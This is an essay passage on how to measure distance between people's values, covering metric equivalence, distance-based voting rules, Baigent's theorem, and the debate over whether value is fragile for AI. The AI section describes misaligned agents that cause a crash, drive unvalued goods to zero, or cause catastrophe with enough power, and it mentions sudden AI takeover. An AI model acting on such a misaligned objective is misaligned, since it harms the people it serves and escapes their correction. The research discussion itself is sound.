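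Davydov and Rotar (2007), in *On Asymptotic Proximity of Distributions*, study sequences of probability distributions that approach each other while both "move away to infinity". In one of their examples, the two sequences are concentrated at the points n and n + 1/n. The gap between these points, 1/n, shrinks to zero, but they note that the points may not be close in another metric. The gap between their squares, for example, is 2 + 1/n², which never falls below 2. Davydov and Rotar call two metrics *uniformly equivalent* if any two sequences that draw together under one metric also draw together under the other. A researcher comparing trajectories needs this condition, which is stronger than having the same topology.

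On a compact space, however, metrics with the same topology are always uniformly equivalent. Suppose we count caring only about fairness and caring only about freedom as possible value states, and treat a share of 0.999 for either value as close to caring only about that value. The state space is then the interval of fairness shares from 0 to 1, including both ends, which is compact. Gita and Hans draw together by every metric with this topology, and both settle on caring only about fairness. This rules out logarithms, which put that endpoint infinitely far away. So whether Gita and Hans draw together depends on whether shares or logarithms describe tiny weights better, which depends on how much the stakes vary.

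In engineering, an earlier definition of incremental stability required the Euclidean distance between trajectories to shrink to zero, so a system could pass or fail depending on the coordinates used to describe it. Zamani and Tabuada remove this dependence by requiring only that all trajectories converge at a guaranteed rate under *some* metric. If everyone doubled their ratio of fairness to freedom every year, they would meet this condition, because the inverse ratio, freedom to fairness, would halve every year, and so would the gap between any two people's inverse ratios. That is fine for an engineer who only wants to know how a generator will behave. For values, it means that we could call people convergent because they converge under one of several defensible metrics, even if they diverge under the others.

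### The nearest consensus

Distances also matter when a group has to decide something before its members agree. One approach is to find the smallest change in people's views that would produce a consensus, and then do what that consensus recommends. In *Distance Rationalization of Voting Rules*, Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko study voting rules that work this way. Each rule combines a definition of consensus with a distance between elections, where an election is a list of everyone's rankings. The winner is the option that wins in the nearest consensus.

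Suppose three people rank x, y, z from best to worst, and two rank y, z, x. Let a consensus be an election in which everyone has the same first choice. Making x everyone's first choice takes four swaps of neighboring options, because x has to move up two places in two rankings. Making y everyone's first choice takes three, because y has to move up one place in three rankings. If distance is the number of swaps, the nearest consensus has y first, so y wins. If distance is the number of people who have to change their ranking, x wins, because x needs two people to change and y needs three.

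Counting swaps gives the Borda voting rule, in which options earn points for their position in each ranking, and counting people gives plurality voting, in which the option with the most first choices wins. The table shows some of the combinations listed in *Distance rationalization of social rules* (Hadjibeyli and Wilson, 2016), with the winner each one gives in this example.

| What counts as a consensus | Distance counts swaps | Distance counts people |
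|---|---|---|
| everyone has the same ranking | Kemeny rule: x | modal ranking rule: x |
| everyone has the same first choice | Borda rule: y | plurality: x |
| one option beats each of the others by a majority | Dodgson's rule: x | voter replacement rule: x |

Small differences between distance metrics can change which voting rule results. Earlier researchers had claimed that the combination in the bottom right corner was Young's rule, which removes the fewest voters needed for one option to beat all the others. In *Rationalizations of Condorcet-Consistent Rules via Distances of Hamming Type*, Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko (2010) showed that the combination actually gives a rule no one had studied, because changing a voter's ranking is different from removing the voter. They did find a metric that produces Young's rule, but they had to design it so that adding some voters while removing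 others makes the distance prohibitively large.

If we allow any distance, we can get nearly any voting rule. Lerer and Nitzan proved this in 1985, and Campbell and Nitzan generalised it a year later. Hadjibeyli and Wilson describe the metric that Campbell and Nitzan used. Two different elections are at distance 1 if one of them has a single winner who also wins or ties in the other, and at distance 2 otherwise. The triangle inequality holds because any two nonzero distances add up to at least 2, the largest possible distance. But the winners are chosen by the rule that the metric is supposed to justify, so the justification is circular.

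The same trick works for trajectories. Suppose two people never return to an earlier state and never pass through a state the other has been in. Let the distance between their states in year t be 1/t, and let every other pair of different states be at distance 1. This is a metric, and the two people converge under it even if one is becoming a saint and the other a torturer. A claim that two people converge in some metric or other is therefore almost trivial. The metric needs a justification that doesn't depend on the trajectories.

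Elkind and colleagues' solution for voting is to consider only *votewise* distances, which start from a distance between single rankings and combine it across voters, for example by adding. This excludes some rules. At least with the usual definitions of consensus, it excludes the single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first choices. But both distances in the table are votewise, so we can't use the restriction to decide whether x or y should win.

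The choice of rule can matter less in large groups if rules are judged by the average distance between the group's ranking and its members' rankings. Bednay, Fleiner and Tasnádi show in *An indifference result for social choice rules in large societies* that if people choose their rankings independently and all rankings are equally likely, then as the group grows, every rule that treats people alike does equally well on average. This holds for the Kemeny distance and many others. But in such a group, any ranking disagrees with the members on about half of all pairs, so the rules do equally well because there is no agreement for them to reflect.

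### A group split 51 to 49

Two people who agree on how to measure distance can still disagree about where the centre of a group is. In 1959 Kemeny proposed two ways to combine rankings. One, now called the Kemeny rule, picks the ranking with the smallest average swap distance to the members' rankings. The other squares each distance before averaging, and *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings* (Lederer, Peters and Wąs, 2024) calls it the Squared Kemeny rule. The Kemeny rule behaves like a median and the Squared Kemeny rule like a mean, as the compromises between weights did for p = 1 and p = 2.

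Suppose 51% of a group has one ranking, 49% has another, and the two rankings disagree on ten pairs.

| Group ranking | Average distance | Average squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| the majority's | 4.9 | 49 |
| halfway between the two | 5.0 | 25 |
| the minority's | 5.1 | 51 |

The Kemeny rule picks the majority's ranking and gives the minority no influence. The Squared Kemeny rule picks a ranking that agrees with each group on five of the ten pairs.

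If 2% of the group then moves from the majority to the minority, the Kemeny ranking reverses all ten pairs at once, while the Squared Kemeny ranking can stay the same. A historian tracking this society's values with the Kemeny rule would report a complete reversal, even though 98% of people hadn't changed their minds. With the Squared Kemeny rule, she would see gradual change as people switched sides. Lederer and colleagues illustrate this gradual change with six hotels whose rankings by price and by guests' ratings disagree on ten pairs. Each time they shift ten percentage points of weight from price to ratings, the combined ranking changes by one swap.

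Young and Levenglick preferred the Kemeny rule in 1978 because it always puts an option first if that option beats every other by a majority, which the Squared Kemeny rule does not. Lederer and colleagues accept that this property is desirable in elections, but think it is unsuitable for combining criteria such as price and quality, where a criterion with 51% of the weight should not have all the influence. They also prove that, for long enough lists, the Squared Kemeny rule never picks the exact reverse of a ranking held by more than a quarter of the group. The Kemeny rule can pick the exact reverse of a ranking held by 49%.

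The halfway ranking has its own drawback as a description of a group's values, since it may be one that nobody holds. There are also usually several halfway rankings, and the rule doesn't determine which to choose. If the two camps disagree about abortion and capital punishment, a halfway ranking might match one camp on abortion and the other on capital punishment, a combination that both may find incoherent.

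### Baigent's theorem

The Kemeny rule's sudden reversal suggests looking for a rule under which small changes in people's rankings never have bigger effects than large ones. Nick Baigent made this precise in 1987. Huang (2004), in *Is proximity preservation rational in social choice theory?*, states the condition as follows. Let p, q and r be lists of everyone's rankings, and let F be the rule that turns each list into a group ranking. The rule *preserves proximity* if

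d(p, q) < d(p, r) implies d(F(p), F(q)) ≤ d(F(p), F(r)),

where the distance between two lists is the sum of the distances between each person's two rankings. Baigent's theorem is that no rule can preserve proximity, treat everyone alike and also adopt any ranking that everyone shares.

Eckert and Lane (2002) give a short version of the proof in *Anonymity, ordinal preference proximity and imposed social choices*. Suppose one person has ranking a and another has ranking b, and consider two possible changes.

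- The first person adopts b, so the total change is d(a, b).
- The two people exchange rankings, so the total change is 2d(a, b).

Because the rule treats everyone alike, the group ranking stays the same when two people exchange rankings a and b. If just one of them adopts the other's ranking, the change is smaller than an exchange, so if the rule preserves proximity, the group ranking can't change then either. The group ranking must therefore be the same whether everyone else adopts a or everyone else adopts b, one person at a time, so the rule can't always produce the ranking that everyone shares.

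Eckert and Lane object that adding up distances assumes we can compare how far different people have moved, which is as questionable as comparing how happy they are. In their own version, they avoid such sums and assume little more than that a change is larger overall if it is larger for someone and smaller for no one. They conclude that the group's ranking can't depend on its members' rankings at all. Huang shows that giving some people more power than others doesn't help either, if the group has at least three members and can reach every group ranking by being unanimous.

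Huang mainly argues, however, that the condition is too strong. It was meant to prevent small changes from having large effects, but it also unreasonably prevents large changes from having small ones. Suppose two people score a policy 0 and 10, and the group's score is the average, 5. If they swap scores, they move 20 points in total and the average stays at 5. If instead only the first person moves, from 0 to 1, the total movement is one point and the average rises to 5.5. Averaging therefore violates the condition, even though nothing seems wrong with averaging.

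Huang proposes a weaker condition, which he calls "clearly rational", that compares two changes only when one is smaller for every person. Averaging violates this condition too. Suppose two people both start at 5. If one moves to 10 and the other to 0, each moves five points and the average stays the same. If both move to 6 instead, each moves one point, but the average rises by one.

The theorem is therefore a weak objection to any particular voting rule, but it is a good reason not to use a group's ranking to measure how much its members have changed. If the two camps in an evenly divided country converted each other, everyone would change their mind, but the country's ranking could stay the same.

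It is also a poor guide to whether people are moving towards a particular view. In *The proximity condition*, Duddy and Piggins (2011) consider the requirement that whenever people's views move closer to one person's view, the group's view must not move further from it. They prove that, within one broad class of rules, only dictatorships meet this requirement. Averaging can violate it. Suppose Jonas scores a policy 5 and two other people score it 0 and 10, so the average is 5. If the person at 0 changes her score to 3, she moves closer to Jonas, but the average rises to 6 and moves away from him.

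## Whether a distance between values can be neutral

A metric can be designed to place a saint's values close to a torturer's, so a claim that values are converging needs a metric chosen for reasons other than producing that result. Ideally, those reasons would not depend on anyone's moral views. Otherwise, people who disagree about ethics will also disagree about whether their disagreements are shrinking.

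There is a simple argument that no distance between value states can be neutral. Anyone who defines one has to decide which disagreements are large and which are small. How much a disagreement matters is itself a moral question, so whoever chooses the distance takes a side on it.

### Torture and table manners

The swap distance counts every disagreement equally, whatever it is about, as Kemeny's neutrality condition requires. Disagreeing about whether torturing a suspect is worse than questioning him adds one swap, and so does disagreeing about whether slurping soup is worse than eating it quietly.

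Adding up disagreements means weighting them, even if each one counts once. A defender of the swap distance could therefore say that it implies nothing about their importance only when there is a single disagreement. Suppose two people disagree about ten points of table manners. Twenty years later they have settled all ten, but one of them now thinks that the police may torture suspects. The number of disagreements has fallen from ten to one. If torture counts a hundred times as much as a point of manners, the distance has risen from 10 to 100. With equal weights, ten points of etiquette outweigh torture, and hardly anyone believes they do.

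We could instead use weights that everyone accepts, but these would cover only some cases. Nearly everyone thinks torture matters more than slurping, but one guest considers whether to eat the pork a question of manners, while another considers it a question of obeying God. If there are moral facts, they may include the correct weights, but we would have to know those facts before we could measure whether people were approaching them.

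So the argument seems right, but it applies only to the size of disagreements, since every metric assigns zero distance to identical value states and a positive distance to different ones. It also doesn't imply that all weightings are equally good. Giving torture more weight than slurping is a moral judgment, but one that few people would object to.

### Distant values and bad values

In *Values determined by “stopping” properties*, Stuart Armstrong worries about procedures that try to find people's true values by letting people change until they no longer want to. Lotus-eaters, who are too contented to want anything else, would pass this test. Because the test applies only to the final state, a series of small changes could end almost anywhere. One remedy he proposes is to penalise the process for moving too far from its starting point, which requires a distance between values. He admits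 that people's initial values are not well defined, but he thinks we can still tell that some values are further from them than others. For example, wanting only paperclips is very far away, and wanting only money is quite far.

A commenter on Armstrong's post objects that values can become arbitrarily distant without becoming arbitrarily bad. A person's values might be represented as a point with 100 coordinates, of which she cares about only the first ten. If each of the other 90 drifts by 10 units, she moves a Euclidean distance of about 95 and doesn't mind. If one of the first ten drifts by 5, she moves only 5 units but may be horrified. The commenter values literature, democracy and the human species, but would accept descendants who had none of them, as long as they were happy and didn't suffer much.

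Another participant asks in what sense the commenter has these values. The commenter wants to experience some of these things personally and doesn't mind if others find them uninteresting. Under this description, a descendant who ignores literature has not drifted from the commenter's values, so "far" matches "bad" more closely. But this improvement comes from describing more accurately what the person cares about, and any measure that ignores this can still go wrong. The commenter gives the example of *Jaccard distance*, the share of two people's combined values that only one of them holds. If they share five values and each has five more, the distance is 10/15, or 0.67. If one of them then acquires fifteen new interests, it rises to 25/30, or 0.83, even if the interests are trivial.

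We could avoid listing values by comparing what two value systems recommend, but recommendations also depend on relative prices. Suppose three people each have a budget to spend on pleasure or flourishing, and they value a unit of flourishing at 900, 1,100 and 100,000 units of pleasure respectively. If a unit of flourishing costs 1,000 times as much as a unit of pleasure, the first person buys only pleasure and the other two buy only flourishing. The second person is then at distance zero from the third and at the maximum distance from the first, even though her values are much closer to the first person's. If flourishing costs a million times as much, all three buy only pleasure and every distance is zero.

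### Distance measured from within

The discussion also includes a measure that uses a person's own values as the yardstick. If U and V are two people's utility functions, the distance from U to V is

d(U, V) = E_U(U) − E_V(U),

where E_V(U) is the utility, according to U, that we should expect if someone who maximises V is in charge. It answers the question "How much would be lost, by my present values, if yours were acted on?" (This is the regret that computer scientists use to compare reward functions.) Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, calls the same quantity "ideal proxy loss" when V is a *proxy*, a simplified stand-in for U.

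In an example adapted from Neth, two people disagree about what a society should produce. The society can produce an amount x of happiness and an amount y of beauty as long as 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20, so each further unit of either uses up more of that limit than the last. Nils values both equally and wants to maximise x + y. Petra values only happiness.

| Who decides | Happiness | Beauty | Value to Nils | Value to Petra |
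|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nils | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 | 3.32 |
| Petra | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

If Petra decides, Nils loses 36% of the value he could have had, and if Nils decides, Petra loses 22%. The distance between them is therefore 0.36 by his values and 0.22 by hers.

No outsider had to decide how much beauty matters, which is an advantage. But the measure isn't neutral between Nils and Petra, because someone has to choose which of the two distances to report, or how to combine them. It also depends on circumstances, since both distances would be zero if nobody could produce any beauty.

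The measure doesn't obey the triangle inequality either, which is disturbing because each generation could happily hand power to the next while the first one's values disappeared entirely. Suppose three generations choose between outcomes a, b and c. The first values them at 1, 0.9 and 0, the second at 0, 1 and 0.9, and the third likes c best. If the second generation decides, it chooses b, and the first loses only 0.1. If the third decides, it chooses c, and the second loses only 0.1, but the first loses 1 because it values c at 0.

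### Judging one's own change

The measure of distance also changes when people revise their values on reflection. Suppose Nils decides that beauty has no value in itself, and so agrees with Petra. He has moved 0.36 by his old values and 0.22 by his new ones. His distance from Petra is now zero, but by his old values, a world run by the new Nils would be exactly as bad as one run by her.

Vojtech Kovarik, in *Values Form a Shifting Landscape (and why you might care)*, describes this situation in general terms. Each value system gives every value system, including itself, a score for how desirable it would be to have. The scores form a landscape, and the landscape changes shape as a person moves through it. His examples are Leela and Morty, two meat-eaters who would both rather have a vegan's values. Leela would be glad of the change afterwards, while Morty would regret it. Kovarik draws curves,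 but invented scores make the same point:

| Who is judging | Score for a meat-eater's values | Score for a vegan's values |
|---|---|---|
| Leela before | 5 | 8 |
| Leela after | 2 | 9 |
| Morty before | 5 | 8 |
| Morty after | 7 | 4 |

Nothing in their scores beforehand distinguishes Leela from Morty. If Morty could change his values at will, he would switch back and forth forever.

Kovarik calls a point *stable* if every small change from it looks like a downgrade. People might hope to reach the stable point that looks best by their present values, or the one that rates highest by its own values, and these may differ. He also describes value drift, in which steps that each seem neutral add up to a major change, as with the three generations. The model is deliberately simple, and Kovarik notes that it cannot explain how abolishing slavery differs from brainwashing. It also still needs a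 distance, because "small change" has no meaning until we know which value systems are close together.

### Is value fragile?

A long-running dispute about artificial intelligence concerns how distance in values relates to distance in outcomes. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argues that a future shaped by almost the right values could contain almost nothing worthwhile. He imagines a mind that has nearly all human values but lacks our dislike of repetition. It might find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time. Another mind might want the feeling of making discoveries or helping friends, without caring whether it really did so. Yudkowsky thinks there is more than one value whose omission alone would leave almost nothing worthwhile, though he doesn't think this is true of every value.

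Katja Grace doubts this in *But exactly how complex and fragile?* Someone who describes a face in words might forget to mention nostrils, but a program that learned from many pictures would probably produce something quite like a face. She expects learned values to have similarly mild errors. She also thinks much depends on whether an AI takes over suddenly or people have time to correct it.

Yudkowsky and Grace mean different things by a small error in values. Yudkowsky means that only one item is missing from a long list, and he assumes that such an error can ruin the outcome. For Grace, an error is small if the resulting values resemble the real ones, and she assumes that the outcome will then resemble a good one. Both assumptions need support beyond the fact that the error is small.

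Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, show how much depends on the measure. In their example, an agent controls two railway switches. It agrees with people about three of the four possible settings:

| Setting | Value to people | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| only the second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
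| only the first train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| both turn, and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent therefore causes a crash. With ten switches there would be 1,024 settings, and an agent could make the same mistake while agreeing with people about more than 99.9% of them. Cross and colleagues prove that if people regard no state of the world as perfect, only complete agreement rules out an agent that would bring about the worst state. If people have at least three grades of value and regard a tenth of all states as perfect, an agent has to be wrong about more than a tenth of states before it would bring about the worst one. In a model where states vary continuously, no rate of disagreement above zero is low enough to be safe.

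This apparent support for Yudkowsky's view that value is fragile depends on measuring distance by the share of states on which two value functions differ. Suppose we instead measure it by the largest gap between their scores for any state, and the agent's score for every state is within 0.05 of the human one. The agent may then overrate the state it chooses by up to 0.05 and underrate the best state by up to 0.05, so people lose at most 0.1, and value is robust under this distance. In the railway example, the agent would let both trains go straight.

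Unfortunately, the first distance is much easier to measure. An engineer can estimate the share of disagreements by testing randomly chosen states, but she would have to check every state, including those nobody has thought of, to be sure of the largest gap. Cross and colleagues prove that dangerous value functions exist, but they don't prove that training is likely to produce one. They expect the most natural functions that pass a strict test to be well aligned, which is close to Grace's view.

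The effect of leaving a value out depends on how values combine. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) proves that in a model with limited resources, if an agent's choices converge, every feature missing from its objective ends up at its lowest possible level. This happened to beauty when Petra was in charge, but Nils lost only 36% of the possible value. If he had valued happiness multiplied by beauty, so that each was worthless without the other, he would have lost everything. Yudkowsky's endlessly repeated experience is likewise more of a disaster if variety multiplies the value of other goods than if it is one good among many.

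Neth also distinguishes the loss compared with the best possible outcome from the loss compared with the status quo, which depends on where the society starts. If it begins with 3 units each of happiness and beauty, Petra's rule reduces its value to Nils from 6 to 4.25. If it begins with 2 units of each, her rule raises that value from 4 to 4.25, so it improves on the status quo even by his values.

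An agent can also do great harm even if it values everything its owners value. Cross and colleagues describe a restaurant agent that, like its owners, cares about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but trades them off differently. It could serve as many meals as possible and give up satisfaction completely.

The harm from a given distance between values also depends on power. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) measure how much information an agent's objective contains about its designer's preferences. They give conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective that scores only outcomes will cause a catastrophe, unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information. If its capabilities are limited by the right amount, the agent produces valuable outcomes instead. The same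 may be true of people. Two people with slightly different values can live as neighbours for decades, but each might be appalled by what the other would do with unlimited power.

### Living without a neutral distance

One response is to choose a distance for a stated purpose. A pollster who wants to predict votes can compare first choices, and someone deciding whether to give a relative power of attorney can ask how much she would lose by her own values. A teacher might prefer something like Yudkowsky's explanation distance. None of them needs a measure that suits everyone. This seems the right approach for most practical questions, but it helps less with the philosophical question of whether reflection converges. People who ask that may want evidence of moral truth, a basis for political compromise or reassurance about their descendants, and each aim could require a different distance.

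A more cautious researcher could report only results that hold under many distances. If two people disagree about torture and soup, and later only about soup, the distance between them has fallen under every weighting that gives torture any weight. But a single new disagreement is enough to prevent such a result, because some weighting will make it outweigh everything they have settled. Suppose they agree about 35 questions, and each has an independent 5% chance of becoming a disagreement over the next decade. The chance that none does is only about 17%, so this method would usually give no answer. Excluding extreme weightings would give more answers, but someone would have to decide which weightings are extreme.

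The last option is to use only facts that can be stated without a distance, such as whether two people's views are compatible, which questions they now answer alike, and whether each endorses the way her own views have changed. These facts still depend on how we describe a value state and which questions we include, so they are not entirely neutral. But they can be more informative than a distance. If two people settle ten disagreements about table manners and begin one about torture, a count of their disagreements falls from ten to one. Readers who are told what the disagreements were about can weigh them for themselves, which they can't do with the count alone.
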